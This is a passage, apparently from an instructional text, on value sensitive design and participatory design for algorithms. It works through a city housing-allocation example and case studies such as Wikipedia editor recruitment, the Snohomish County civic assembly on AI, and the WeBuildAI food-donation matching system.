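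Another early project shows why indirect stakeholders matter. Kahn, Friedman and others studied whether a large screen with a live view of a public square could replace an office window. The office workers would use the screen, but the camera also filmed everyone who crossed the square, so the researchers surveyed 750 of those people and interviewed 30. In the early results, the people on camera worried more than the office workers about where their images might appear, and more women than men were concerned about privacy.

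Interviewers can help designers improve a system by asking people why they object to it. Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who dislikes a video system that lets her family check on her. If the interviewer asks why, she may explain that she is happy for her family to know that she has visitors but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. The designers could then build a system that reports a visit without showing the visitor's face.

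Interviews work less well for effects that nobody has experienced yet. To explore these, designers use value scenarios, which are short stories about a technology in use. The stories include people who never use the technology, and what might happen if it spread widely or stayed in use for years. Designers may write them before they meet any stakeholders, as one team did for phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers. In another project, homeless young people wrote scenarios about mobile phones and safety.

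A scenario for the city might begin with Omar sleeping on his cousin's sofa. He hears that shelter stays raise an applicant's score, so he moves into a shelter, and others do the same. The shelters fill up, and the city can no longer tell from their records who has nowhere else to go. The city could not have learned this from past records, because nobody had a reason to behave that way before the score existed.

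### Dams and flows

Designers may end up with a long list of possible features and stakeholders who disagree about them. A technique called value dams and flows shortens the list. Designers first remove every option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects. These objections are the dams. Designers then favour the remaining options that many stakeholders like, which are the flows.

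An early use of dams and flows was at a large software company that was building a shared library of code and programming knowledge for its staff. Employees cared about privacy and their reputations, whether they were contributing or asking questions. The designers used dams and flows to select the software's features and the company's policies for using it. For example, they considered anonymous posting together with whether managers should reward contributors in annual performance reviews.

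Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have treated a feature as a dam when about 7–10% of stakeholders object to it, but they call the right figure an open research question. The result also depends on how the designers group stakeholders. Suppose the city proposes a public web page where applicants can follow their place on the waiting list by name. Of 200 applicants, 140 like the idea. Twelve have fled violent partners, who could use the page to find them, and all twelve strongly object. They make up only 6% of applicants, which is below the cut-off, so the city can keep the page, and its popularity makes it a flow. If the designers treat people who have fled violence as a separate group, all of its members object and the city has to drop the page.

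Using the technique also involves an ethical judgement, because a dam gives a determined minority a veto. In a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi defended, enough small gains for the majority would outweigh the twelve objections.

A veto is most useful when a system can do without the vetoed feature. For instance, researchers showed patients with heart implants several ways of protecting the devices from hackers, including a bracelet with a password on it and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. They could drop any that patients found objectionable and keep the others. The two flats, however, have to go to someone. Lena would strongly object to ranking by shelter risk, and Ruth to ranking by emergency visits or by benefit. Each of them is a third of the applicants, so their objections would rule out every rule.

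### From a value to a testable requirement

A programmer can't directly implement a value as general as "protect privacy". The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy for translating values into design requirements, and *Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) applies it to AI. The top level of the hierarchy is a value. The next level consists of norms, which are properties the technology should have to support that value. Each norm is then translated into design requirements specific enough to implement.

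Each entry exists for the sake of the one above it. It may be a means to that entry, contribute to it, make it possible or remove an obstacle to it. For example, stakeholders might decide that privacy requires informed consent and confidentiality. The designers could then obtain consent through an explicit opt-in and protect confidentiality with encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting them.

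The city could work privacy down to a test as follows.

| Level | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy |
| Norm | Only staff who assess health needs may learn about an applicant's health |
| Design requirement | Other caseworkers see an applicant's shelter risk and combined score, but no health data |
| Test | Open 500 test records from an ordinary caseworker's account and check that no health data appear |

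The software could pass this test and still violate the norm. Suppose the combined score gives equal weight to shelter risk and emergency visits, and a caseworker sees that Lena has a shelter risk of 40 and a combined score of 55. The caseworker can double 55 and subtract 40 to get 70, Lena's predicted risk of frequent emergency visits. The designers would have to revise the requirement so that the software also hides the shelter risk, or shows only the order of the applicants.

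Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that the lower levels of the hierarchy do not follow logically from the higher ones. Stakeholders may accept a value but interpret it differently, or accept a norm but reject the requirement based on it. The hierarchy helps them say exactly where they disagree.

Applicants might, for example, want the city to erase their records once it has let the flats. This would protect their privacy but reduce accountability, because nobody could check the city's decisions afterwards. Value sensitive design calls such a conflict a value tension. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat most tensions as limits on the range of workable designs, rather than as a choice between two values. The city could keep a sealed copy of each record until the appeal period ends and then delete it. It would still have to decide how long that period should be.

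### Recruiting editors on Wikipedia

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, took the method as far as a working algorithm and tested it in the field. They worked with WikiProjects, groups of Wikipedia volunteers who look after articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. The number of these groups had once reached about 2,157, but by July 2017 only 506 were active. The researchers wanted to build software that would suggest new members. Their version of the method has five steps:

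1. Understand the stakeholders.
2. Choose algorithms and build prototypes.
3. Decide how to work with the community.
4. Deploy the algorithms and refine them.
5. Evaluate whether people accept the algorithms, how accurate they are and what effect they have.

For the first step, the researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Many organisers welcomed help with recruiting. They tended to prefer editors with some experience who had worked on articles about the project's subject. They also wanted to see why the software suggested someone, and to make the final decision themselves. One organiser did not want to "coldly spam invites by algorithm".

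Wikipedia as a whole had different priorities because it was losing active editors and needed to keep beginners as well as experienced people. Zhu and colleagues relied on earlier studies for the views of newcomers. The newcomers therefore had no direct say at this stage, even though the software's rankings would affect whether they received an invitation.

In the second step, the researchers ruled out automatic invitations because organisers strongly objected to them, and built four rankings to reflect the different views of who would fit in. Two were based on interests: one counted a person's recent edits to the project's articles, and the other compared the broad topics that the person and the project covered. The other two were based on relationships: one used a person's messages to current members, and the other used the articles that the person and the members had both edited. The software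 also ranked beginners, with 5 to 99 edits, separately from people with 100 to 999, so that experienced editors would not crowd out the beginners.

The third step covered the researchers' own conduct. They published their plan on Wikipedia's public forums and let organisers sign up instead of enrolling them.

Over the next six months the researchers sent out four batches of suggestions and changed the algorithm in response to complaints. Organisers noticed vandals in the first batch, so the researchers filtered out anyone with a block, a ban or a warning. They rewrote the explanations, which organisers had found unhelpful. They withdrew two rankings that had confused some organisers, one based on topics and one based on messages to members. Later they restored the topic ranking with a new explanation, and raised the minimum for the simplest ranking from one recent edit on the project's articles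 to five.

Removing the message-based ranking meant losing useful information, because earlier research had found that personal contacts were a good sign that a newcomer would become a successful contributor. The design prioritised what organisers could understand and accept over what past data predicted.

Sixteen organisers from 18 projects used the tool. They received 385 suggestions and sent 100 invitations, inviting beginners and experienced editors at almost the same rate. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 3.24 to people suggested by the count of recent edits, and between 2.33 and 2.76 to those from the other rankings. The count of recent edits was the simplest algorithm and the closest to what organisers had asked for.

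The effects on the newcomers were less even. Experienced editors who received an organiser's invitation made 81% as many edits to the project's articles in the following week as in the week before, compared with 38% for similar editors who received nothing. The difference is 43 percentage points, not the 43% increase that Zhu and colleagues report, and both groups became less active. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 74 points.

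Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers may have picked the people who were most likely to stay. When the researchers sent a standard invitation to randomly chosen editors whom the algorithms had rated as suitable, it made no measurable difference. The organisers' invitations may have worked because they were personal, or because the organisers then helped the editors, but the study cannot separate these explanations from the organisers' choice of whom to invite.

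The researchers designed the ranking to reflect Wikipedia's concern for beginners, and organisers did invite them, but the invitations had no measurable effect on beginners' editing. One beginner replied that they could not find the project page.

The study is good evidence that consulting people can change an algorithm and lead to one they are willing to use. It is weaker evidence that the method produces better algorithms, because the researchers did not compare their tool with one that engineers had built without consulting anyone. They also acknowledge that involving stakeholders throughout takes more time and effort.

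### Standards and toolkits for AI

In 2021 the engineering association IEEE published a standard based on similar ideas, IEEE 7000, which covers AI and other systems. Engineers who follow it study the setting in which people will use a system, identify and rank the values at stake with stakeholders, and turn those values into requirements. They then trace the requirements through the design and keep a record that others can inspect. To find values they might otherwise miss, they consider the system's consequences, the duties it touches and its effects on people's character. IEEE 7000 standardises the process but not the outcome, so the city could follow every step and still choose a weighting that Ruth considers unjust.

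For AI, Aizenberg and van den Hoven instead place four values from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity) at the top of the hierarchy, and ask stakeholders to work out what these require in each setting. Stakeholders may decide that part of a job should remain with people. For example, a university could use software to recommend courses that fit a student's grades and specialisation. But a human adviser also builds trust, calms an anxious student and may suggest a subject the student had never considered, which a designer who looked only at the recommendations would overlook.

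Many developers now meet these ideas through toolkits, such as decks of cards or websites with questions to answer during a project. The founders' group produced the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 cards that prompts designers to think about stakeholders, long-term effects and widespread use. According to the method's website, *About VSD*, designers have used the cards in East Africa while planning national health care systems.

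*Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) examines how well responsible AI toolkits reflect value sensitive design. From 63 toolkits, Sadek and colleagues kept 21 that were meant for technical staff and did not focus on regulation. Only 6 of the 21 showed signs of recent use. They chose two of these, one from Nokia and one from MIT, and held four workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers. The values in value sensitive design closely matched those of responsible AI, and participants found that examples and open-ended questions helped them build values into their systems.

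However, all the participants were AI researchers. A toolkit may help developers think about privacy without putting them in contact with the people whose privacy is at stake. Sadek and colleagues cite an earlier review of 27 toolkits, which found that the toolkits recommend involving stakeholders but offer little guidance on how to find or engage them.

### Objections and replies

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory for deciding between conflicting values. A survey can show that most applicants value speed more than privacy, but not whether they should. She warned that without such a theory, designers may treat what people value as what they ought to value.

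The founders were aware of this risk, and wrote in their 2003 paper that facts alone do not imply values. Their usual reply is that designers can often find a solution that serves both values, and that the method aims for "progress, not perfection". Designers can also sometimes leave the ranking to others, as Borning and his colleagues did with UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a region might develop over twenty years or more under different transport and land-use policies. People can look up the results they care about, such as how many acres of farmland a plan would convert to urban use or how many journeys residents would make on foot. Elected officials and citizens then argue over the results.

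This reply works for a program that informs a debate, but not for one that has to produce a single ranking of applicants. But adding an ethical theory would not necessarily solve the problem. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and the four values in the European charter can conflict. Manders-Huits is right that the method gives no answer when values conflict, but a designer who writes a fixed objective has the same problem.

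Critics also complain that many projects never reach the technical investigation. Researchers discuss values with stakeholders, or assess an existing product, and leave engineers to work out what to build. The browser and Wikipedia projects went further, but Zhu and colleagues explain why this is hard. Stakeholders struggle to comment on algorithms they do not understand, and nobody has a general way to translate their comments into changes in an algorithm. An organiser's complaint about vandals leads directly to a filter, but if Ruth says that the city's process is humiliating, it is much less clear what a programmer should change.

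Another criticism came from within value sensitive design. In 2012 Borning and Michael Muller argued that its supporters should moderate their claims about universal values and treat their lists of values with more caution. They also wanted publications to give more room to participants' voices, and researchers to be open about their own viewpoint.

The 2003 paper presented the claim that certain values are universal as a defining feature of the method, while allowing that cultures express them differently. Its example was the Inuit, who maintain some forms of privacy in an igloo without separate rooms. By 2017, Friedman and colleagues had dropped universal values from their summary of the theory. They acknowledged that a list of values can lead designers to favour those on it over others that matter just as much, and they asked researchers to describe their own backgrounds. But the older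 idea is still used in practice, as in the workshops that Sadek and colleagues ran in 2023, where participants worked from a list of "universal values".

The founders have also developed ways for participants to express themselves more directly, such as the scenarios that homeless young people wrote. Researchers still have to interpret what they collect. For the study of the public square, they wrote a 36-page manual for sorting people's answers into categories. If someone said the university could film the square because it owned it, the researchers filed the answer under property, though another team might have filed it under authority.

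In value sensitive design, designers still interpret what people tell them and decide how to respond. They choose which groups to consult, how many objections count as a dam and when a norm is specific enough to build. In 2021 Friedman, Harbers and colleagues listed eight open challenges for the method, including power, how to prioritise values and how to evaluate the method. The city could interview Lena, record her concerns accurately and trace each one to a requirement, but the method would not oblige it to change the weight on emergency visits.

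## Participatory design: sharing decisions with the people affected

Participatory design gives the people affected part of the decision. If Lena and the other applicants objected to the weight on emergency visits, the city could not note the objection and carry on, because it would have agreed beforehand that the weights needed their consent. If the city only consulted them, it could listen carefully and still carry on.

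### From trade unions to AI

The tradition began in Norway in the early 1970s, when the Iron and Metal Workers' Union worried that computers would let employers plan and monitor its members' work more closely. The union worked with researchers from the Norwegian Computing Center, including Kristen Nygaard, a co-creator of the programming language Simula. The researchers first planned to study the new systems and write reports for the union, but soon decided that the project's results would be whatever union members did with what they learned. Workers at several plants then investigated their employers' plans themselves and drew up demands. In 1975 Norway's main union and employer federations signed an agreement that required employers to explain planned computer systems in plain language. It also let workers elect representatives, known as data stewards, to deal with these systems.

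Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. In UTOPIA, which started in 1981, Nordic graphic workers' unions and computer scientists designed page-layout tools for newspapers. The typographers got little from the researchers' technical descriptions, so the team built mock-ups from paper, plywood and cardboard, with an empty box standing in for a laser printer. Laying out pages on these mock-ups let the typographers show the designers where a proposed tool got in their way.

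North American researchers took up the approach and held the first Participatory Design Conference in Seattle in 1990. The methods spread more easily than the bargaining power behind them. A Scandinavian union had national agreements, its own experts and, as a last resort, the ability to strike. Ruth, Omar and Lena do not work for the city, may never have met, and cannot withhold anything the city needs. AI researchers who invite people like them to a workshop have often used methods such as cardboard mock-ups without a binding agreement to share decisions.

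AI also makes mock-ups harder to build. A typographer could learn most of what mattered about a printer from an empty box standing in for it, but people who try a scoring model on a few cases can't tell which of several thousand applicants it will rank wrongly.

### Placing a project

In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked projects on an eight-rung ladder by how much power they gave citizens. On the lowest two rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people may learn about a plan, comment on it or advise on it, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

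The city informs applicants if it publishes its formula, consults them if it surveys them about the weights, and placates them if it gives two of them seats on a panel it can overrule. Participatory design requires at least partnership, where the city cannot change the weights unless the applicants agree.

Arnstein's ladder has only one dimension and treats citizens and officials as two opposing groups, though Arnstein acknowledged that both sides contain rival groups. If the city gave Ruth complete control, the arrangement would reach the top of the ladder, but Lena might be worse off than before.

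In "Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance" (2006), the political scientist Archon Fung replaced the single scale with three questions about who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and what authority they have. Participants may be volunteers, invited groups or people drawn by lot. They may listen, state their preferences, or deliberate until they agree. Their authority ranges from none, where they only learn something, to advising officials, to making the decision themselves.

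Fung did not assume that more authority is always better. An open meeting with full power over the two flats would favour applicants who were free to attend and could bring many friends. The right combination depends on what the participation is for, and its supporters have at least three purposes in mind.

### Knowledge, rights and power

Some want participation because affected people know things that designers do not. Applicants know that shelter records miss people who sleep in cars, which the city's analysts may not realise. On this view, the city should look for people whose experiences differ from each other's and from the analysts', including caseworkers and families who gave up applying. The group need not represent the population, since ten people with the same experience can tell the city little more than one can. The process succeeds if it leads to a better system, for example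 by exposing mistakes that the analysts would have missed.

This argument is a stronger case for listening to people than for sharing decisions with them. The city could pay applicants for interviews, learn about the cars and keep every decision for itself, as designers can in value sensitive design. The UTOPIA project suggests a partial answer, because much of what the typographers knew came out only when they worked with the mock-ups. People may also say more when they have some control over what happens next. An applicant who suspects that the city will use her answers against her has good reason to keep quiet. But experience has limits too, because someone like Ruth can know what a winter in a shelter is like without knowing how many people the model misranks.

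A different argument is that people bound by a rule should help make it, even if they know nothing the analysts don't. Lena would then be entitled to a say simply because the formula decides whether she gets a flat. The city should include everyone the rule binds, or choose representatives by a method they could all accept. The process succeeds if each person had a fair and real chance to influence the rule, even if the new formula prevents no more homelessness than the old one.

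Councillors seldom see the choices inside a specification, which weakens the objection that residents already elect a city council to make rules for them. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026), Jared Mead, a council member in Snohomish County, Washington, says that most elected officials, including himself, have little idea how government uses AI. It is also hard to say whom a rule affects. The housing formula affects Ruth most, but taxpayers fund the flats, and some people who will need a flat next year are still living at home.

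When a rule binds a whole population, organisers often choose participants by lot. This suits a rule that affects everyone about equally, but it works badly when the rule mainly affects a small group. If 2% of a city's residents had ever applied for homeless housing, a random group of 29 residents would include no past applicants 56% of the time.

For others, participation is a way to shift power. The city owns the flats, holds the data and sets the agenda of every meeting. To change that, it would have to work with the people who have the least influence, preferably through an organisation they run themselves and with money for their own experts, as the Norwegian metalworkers had. A random sample of residents would be the wrong choice because homeowners would outnumber homeless people. Participation succeeds if applicants can afterwards stop or demand something they could not before.

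Participation can also have the opposite effect. After a few workshops, the city could claim that applicants had approved its formula. This is a serious risk because participants often have little influence. Organisations also have their own hierarchies, so a tenants' group led by parents might press for Lena's child and forget Ruth.

A single project can therefore achieve one aim of participation and fail at another. Suppose twelve applicants spend a month with the analysts and discover the problem with the shelter records. The city corrects the records but refuses to let the applicants vote on the weights. This should satisfy people who wanted better information, but not those who think applicants have a right to help make the rule. Letting a random group of residents set the weights by a binding vote would largely meet the argument from rights, but homeless applicants might then have less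 influence than they had in the workshops.

### Child welfare: the metric and the model

Child welfare agencies across the United States use predictive risk models, which draw on government records to help staff make decisions about families. Two studies asked people who are affected by such models or work with them for their views, but started from different questions.

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of technical definitions of fairness but knew little about which ones matched the views of the people concerned. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues studied what stakeholders consider fair. The team included Alexandra Chouldechova, who had shown why fairness metrics conflict, and Haiyi Zhu, who had led the Wikipedia study.

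The team built an interface where people could examine the data and the model's predictions, rather than asking them to choose a definition of fairness. An interviewer asked about their reasoning as they explored. Someone might say that two families with the same score should not be treated alike because one has had more contact with public services and so has a longer record. A list of fairness metrics would give that person no way to raise this complaint about the data.

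In a user study, Cheng and colleagues found that the method let stakeholders express their views on fairness comprehensively. This partly answers the objection that ordinary people cannot comment usefully on algorithms. But the researchers tested whether people could express their views, and an agency would still have to decide which ones to act on and how.

The interviews also started with an existing model. Stapleton (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use such models at all. Seven design workshops brought together 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. They worried that current models perpetuate the system's existing problems or make them worse. They suggested ways to reduce the harm, new uses of data that would support families and communities, and alternatives that needed little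 or no technology.

The difference matters because a fairer metric cannot make up for choosing the wrong problem. Suppose a family comes to an agency's attention because the parents cannot afford heating. A model might correctly predict that the agency will hear about the family again, and its predictions might be equally accurate for every racial group. A parent could reasonably object that the family needs a heating grant, not an investigation. Nobody could build that objection into the software as a constraint, because it concerns what the agency should be doing.

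Thirty-five people cannot show how common these opinions are among families or staff, and workshops that invite people to imagine alternatives will produce some. These limits hardly matter for the argument from knowledge, since an objection can be sound even if only one person raises it. They matter more for the argument from rights, because 35 people cannot reject a model on behalf of everyone it affects. Stapleton leans towards the argument from power, and suggests that researchers might work in solidarity with affected communities, possibly to circumvent or oppose the agencies. Researchers who do so would find it hard to get an agency to share its decisions with them, and many participatory projects depend on that cooperation.

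### Running a process: Snohomish County, 2026

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to let a civic assembly draft rules for the county's own use of AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). A civic assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who study a question and make recommendations. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran this one with money from five foundations. The assembly shows how organisers can handle each stage of a participatory process and where difficulties arise.

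**Choosing participants.** Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses. It delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. From those who replied, it drew a random sample that matched the county's population on characteristics such as age, gender, race and location.

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both put the assembly's membership at 40. According to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with a company whose chief executive addressed the assembly, organisers selected 40 people, but 32 came on the first day and 29 worked on the final recommendations.

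Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington's minimum wage. The organisers also provided childcare. These measures probably brought in people who never attend council meetings, but a lottery cannot include people who ignore the invitation letter. Matching the sample on age and race does not correct for differences in interest in AI or weekend availability.

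For the two flats, a lottery among all residents would miss most of the people concerned. The city could instead draw names from its waiting list and ask shelters and outreach workers to find people who are not on it.

The assembly met over three weekends in May and June 2026. To learn enough to take part, members heard from specialists in technology and law, and from a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and a program that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers.

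Assembly members did not hear from any county employees because the county executive's office kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Several members objected that they were writing policy for people they could not question. Council member Nate Nehring, who co-sponsored the assembly, had recommended sending someone from the IT department. Independence was a reasonable concern, but staff could have answered questions in one session and left before the debate.

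An argument about error rates shows how much technical knowledge a group may need. Some members proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a limit nearer 5%. Neither limit is much use without specifying the kind of error. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 emergency calls involve a cardiac arrest. A program that never detects one is wrong only 3% of the time, so it meets both limits. A program that detects 27 of the 30 but raises 60 false alarms is far more useful, yet it fails the stricter limit because it is wrong 6.3% of the time.

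Members were capable of seeing this. Al Hleileh, the company executive who spoke to them, recalled that they asked whether a system could be wrong in a specific case and not just on average. They needed somebody to connect that question to the proposal on the wall. The city could prepare its applicants by asking them to rank a few invented cases by hand, perhaps using the table of Ruth, Omar and Lena, before showing them a formula.

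**Asking whether to build at all.** The county asked how it should use AI, but some members arrived hoping the answer would be that it shouldn't. After seeing the list of tools already in use, one asked why they were there. Facilitators limited the discussion to matters the county controls directly. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that they brushed aside concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations outside the sessions, and the facilitators eventually agreed to append them to the final report.

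Organisers have to set some limits if an assembly is to produce anything a county can use in three weekends, but whoever sets the question has already made part of the decision. The assembly took back some of that decision with its only unanimous recommendation, which was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem, considering factors such as accuracy and accountability. A city that wants an honest answer about whether to use AI should ask before signing a contract for the software, because refusing it afterwards costs money.

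On the last weekend, members edited the proposals together, then voted anonymously. A proposal needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of the more than 50 proposals passed. Members recommended that people always make the final decisions and that the county disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails. Over 95% agreed that an employee should check any algorithmic result that harms a resident and offer a way to appeal it.

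A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or class of job, failed with 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 required.

A high threshold prevents a bare majority from speaking for everyone, and the assembly's report still listed proposals with more than half of the votes as having "broad support". But the threshold also let six members block a restriction on AI, which favoured existing practice, including tools the county had bought without asking residents. The organisers could have reduced this effect by also asking whether 80% of members supported keeping each existing tool.

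The assembly was writing general policy. When participants help to specify a particular system, the record also has to connect each request to a change in the software, or to a reason for leaving it alone. The city's record might look like this:

| Applicants' request | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count nights in a car as homelessness | Applicants and city agreed | Staff ask about it at intake, and analysts retrain the model |
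| Stop using emergency visits | Applicants split 7–5 against; Lena dissented | No change, but another vote in a year |
| Let outsiders check the shelter records before launch | Applicants and city agreed | Launch moves back three months |

Lena could see from this record that the other applicants had outvoted her and that no analyst had simply ignored her. It also showed when she could try again.

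Before the assembly met, the Herald reported that the council would be expected to say which recommendations it planned to implement, which it did not, and why. Members presented their report on 8 July 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The following week, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council had recognised the assembly's work. That appears to be the latest step on record, and it is unclear whether any of the 35 recommendations has become county policy.

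Mead had told Sanford in June that the council probably could not adopt all of them and would amend those it did, but that he would be disappointed if it simply filed them away. Some members already doubted that the council would take them seriously.

In Fung's terms, the assembly was a group drawn by lot that deliberated, voted and gave advice. Its members controlled their recommendations but not what the county did next. This counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder, a harsh word for a process that council members publicly supported and that taught participants a good deal. The assembly met the argument from rights better than the argument from power, because residents had a fairly equal chance of selection but no way to hold the council to the assembly's conclusions.

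The assembly recommended a "human oversight board" of technical experts, community members and county employees, which would classify AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them. This would give residents a continuing role after the assembly dispersed. Their power would depend on whether the board could stop the county from using a system or only publish its objections.

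## Letting participants build and vote on the objective

The assembly in Snohomish County voted on written recommendations, which officials would still have to interpret before any software changed. A more direct approach is to put participants' judgements into the objective function. The city could fit a separate formula to the choices that Ruth, Omar, Lena and each caseworker make between imaginary applicants, then count each formula's choice as a vote on who gets each flat.

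For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year trying this with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose a convenient recipient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. 412 Food Rescue wanted software that would distribute the food more fairly. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to balance the two.

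### Turning answers into formulas

Lee and colleagues recruited three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The researchers used earlier interviews with stakeholders to choose the factors the software would consider. These were travel time; the number of clients an organisation serves; the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood; the donations it has recently received; the time since the last one; and whether the food is a common type.

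Each participant then compared 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get a donation. To turn the answers into a formula, the researchers used a Thurstone–Mosteller model, which treats every choice as a noisy comparison of two scores. A recipient with characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on has the score

u(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ,

where β₁ is the weight that this participant gives to the first factor. On any particular occasion the recipient may seem somewhat better or worse than its score, by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of choosing recipient b over recipient a is

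P(b over a) = Φ( (u(b) − u(a)) / √2 ).

Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability, which is 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as b's score rises further above the other. The software looks for the weights that best fit the participant's answers.

Suppose the model estimates that one volunteer's score for a pantry falls by 0.05 for every minute of driving and rises by 0.04 for every percentage point of poverty. This volunteer would drive up to eight more minutes to reach an area where poverty is ten points higher. A pantry 10 minutes away with 15% poverty scores 0.10, and one 25 minutes away with 45% poverty scores 0.55. The model predicts that the volunteer would choose the poorer, more distant pantry about 62% of the time.

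Fifteen participants also wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Most of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the software could update its model of their views. Finally, the researchers showed each participant graphs of both models without saying which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

Among the 14 people with full results, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of answers on 50 new comparisons, and the handwritten rules 78%. Individual results differed widely. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, while the same person's rule was right 80% of the time. Another participant kept his own rule even though the learned model predicted his answers better, because he thought a policy should come from principles rather than a series of individual reactions.

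### Counting the votes

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. In each ranking, the last recipient gets no points and each higher place gets one point more, so three recipients would get two, one and zero points. The recipient with the highest total across all the rankings comes first.

Participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly all gave staff the largest share, because staff see the whole operation. Each group's votes were then split equally among its members, so each of the three staff models had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight recipient organisations had three.

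In the following invented example, the members of each group agree with one another.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Church pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | Youth club | Church pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Youth club | Church pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Church pantry | Shelter | Youth club |

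The shelter gets 46 + 48 + 38 + 11 = 143 points, the church pantry gets 92 + 22 = 114, and the youth club gets 24 + 19 = 43. The shelter wins, although the church pantry ranks above it in 57 of the 100 votes. A supporter of the Borda rule would call this reasonable because no group ranks the shelter last.

But suppose the youth club is closed that afternoon. With two recipients left, a first choice is worth one point, and the church pantry beats the shelter by 57 to 43. The food now goes to the pantry instead, even though nobody has changed their mind about either recipient. The Borda rule violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third. Such a reversal could happen in practice, since the recipients that are open and can take the food change from one donation to the next. With hundreds of recipients, one closure will rarely matter, but it could decide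 a close case.

The group weights also affect the result. If each of the 23 models had one vote, the shelter would still win 14 to 9 with the youth club closed.

The software shows a dispatcher the top twelve recipients, with their points and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Almost all the participants welcomed this, because a dispatcher may have information that the software lacks. It also lets staff, who already hold the most votes, overrule everyone else.

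### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from five months in 2018. They compared its choices with those of the dispatchers and those of a program that picked recipients at random.

| | Participants' algorithm | Dispatchers | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 42 | 68 | 32 |
| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles | – |
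| Median poverty rate in the receiving area | 21.6% | 18.3% | – |

The Gini index is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of the donations under the dispatchers and about 20% under the participants' algorithm. Random choice spread the food more evenly still, but it could not favour poorer areas. The participants' algorithm did favour them, and it also shortened the typical journey, so in this test greater fairness did not reduce efficiency.

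The comparison is probably biased in the algorithm's favour. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or did not handle the food in question, but they assumed that whichever organisation the software chose would accept. Dispatchers had to find one that would, so some of the unevenness in their choices may reflect which organisations answered the phone.

The test also can't show that participation caused the improvement. Dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had used recently, and almost any rule that counted past donations would have corrected this. The test also didn't include an objective written by experts for comparison. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) designed their own matching algorithm using 412 Food Rescue's data and also reported a large gain in fairness over existing practice, but nobody has run the two algorithms on the same donations.

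An expert-written objective has worked in a similar service in Indiana, which finds food banks for truckloads of food that buyers have rejected. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) defines fairness as an equal amount of food for each food-insecure person that a food bank serves. The software finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person so far. The researchers proved that no driver travels more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes a food bank, and that no method can guarantee both a lower limit and reasonable fairness. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled 12% further on average, and food banks' shares per person became almost equal.

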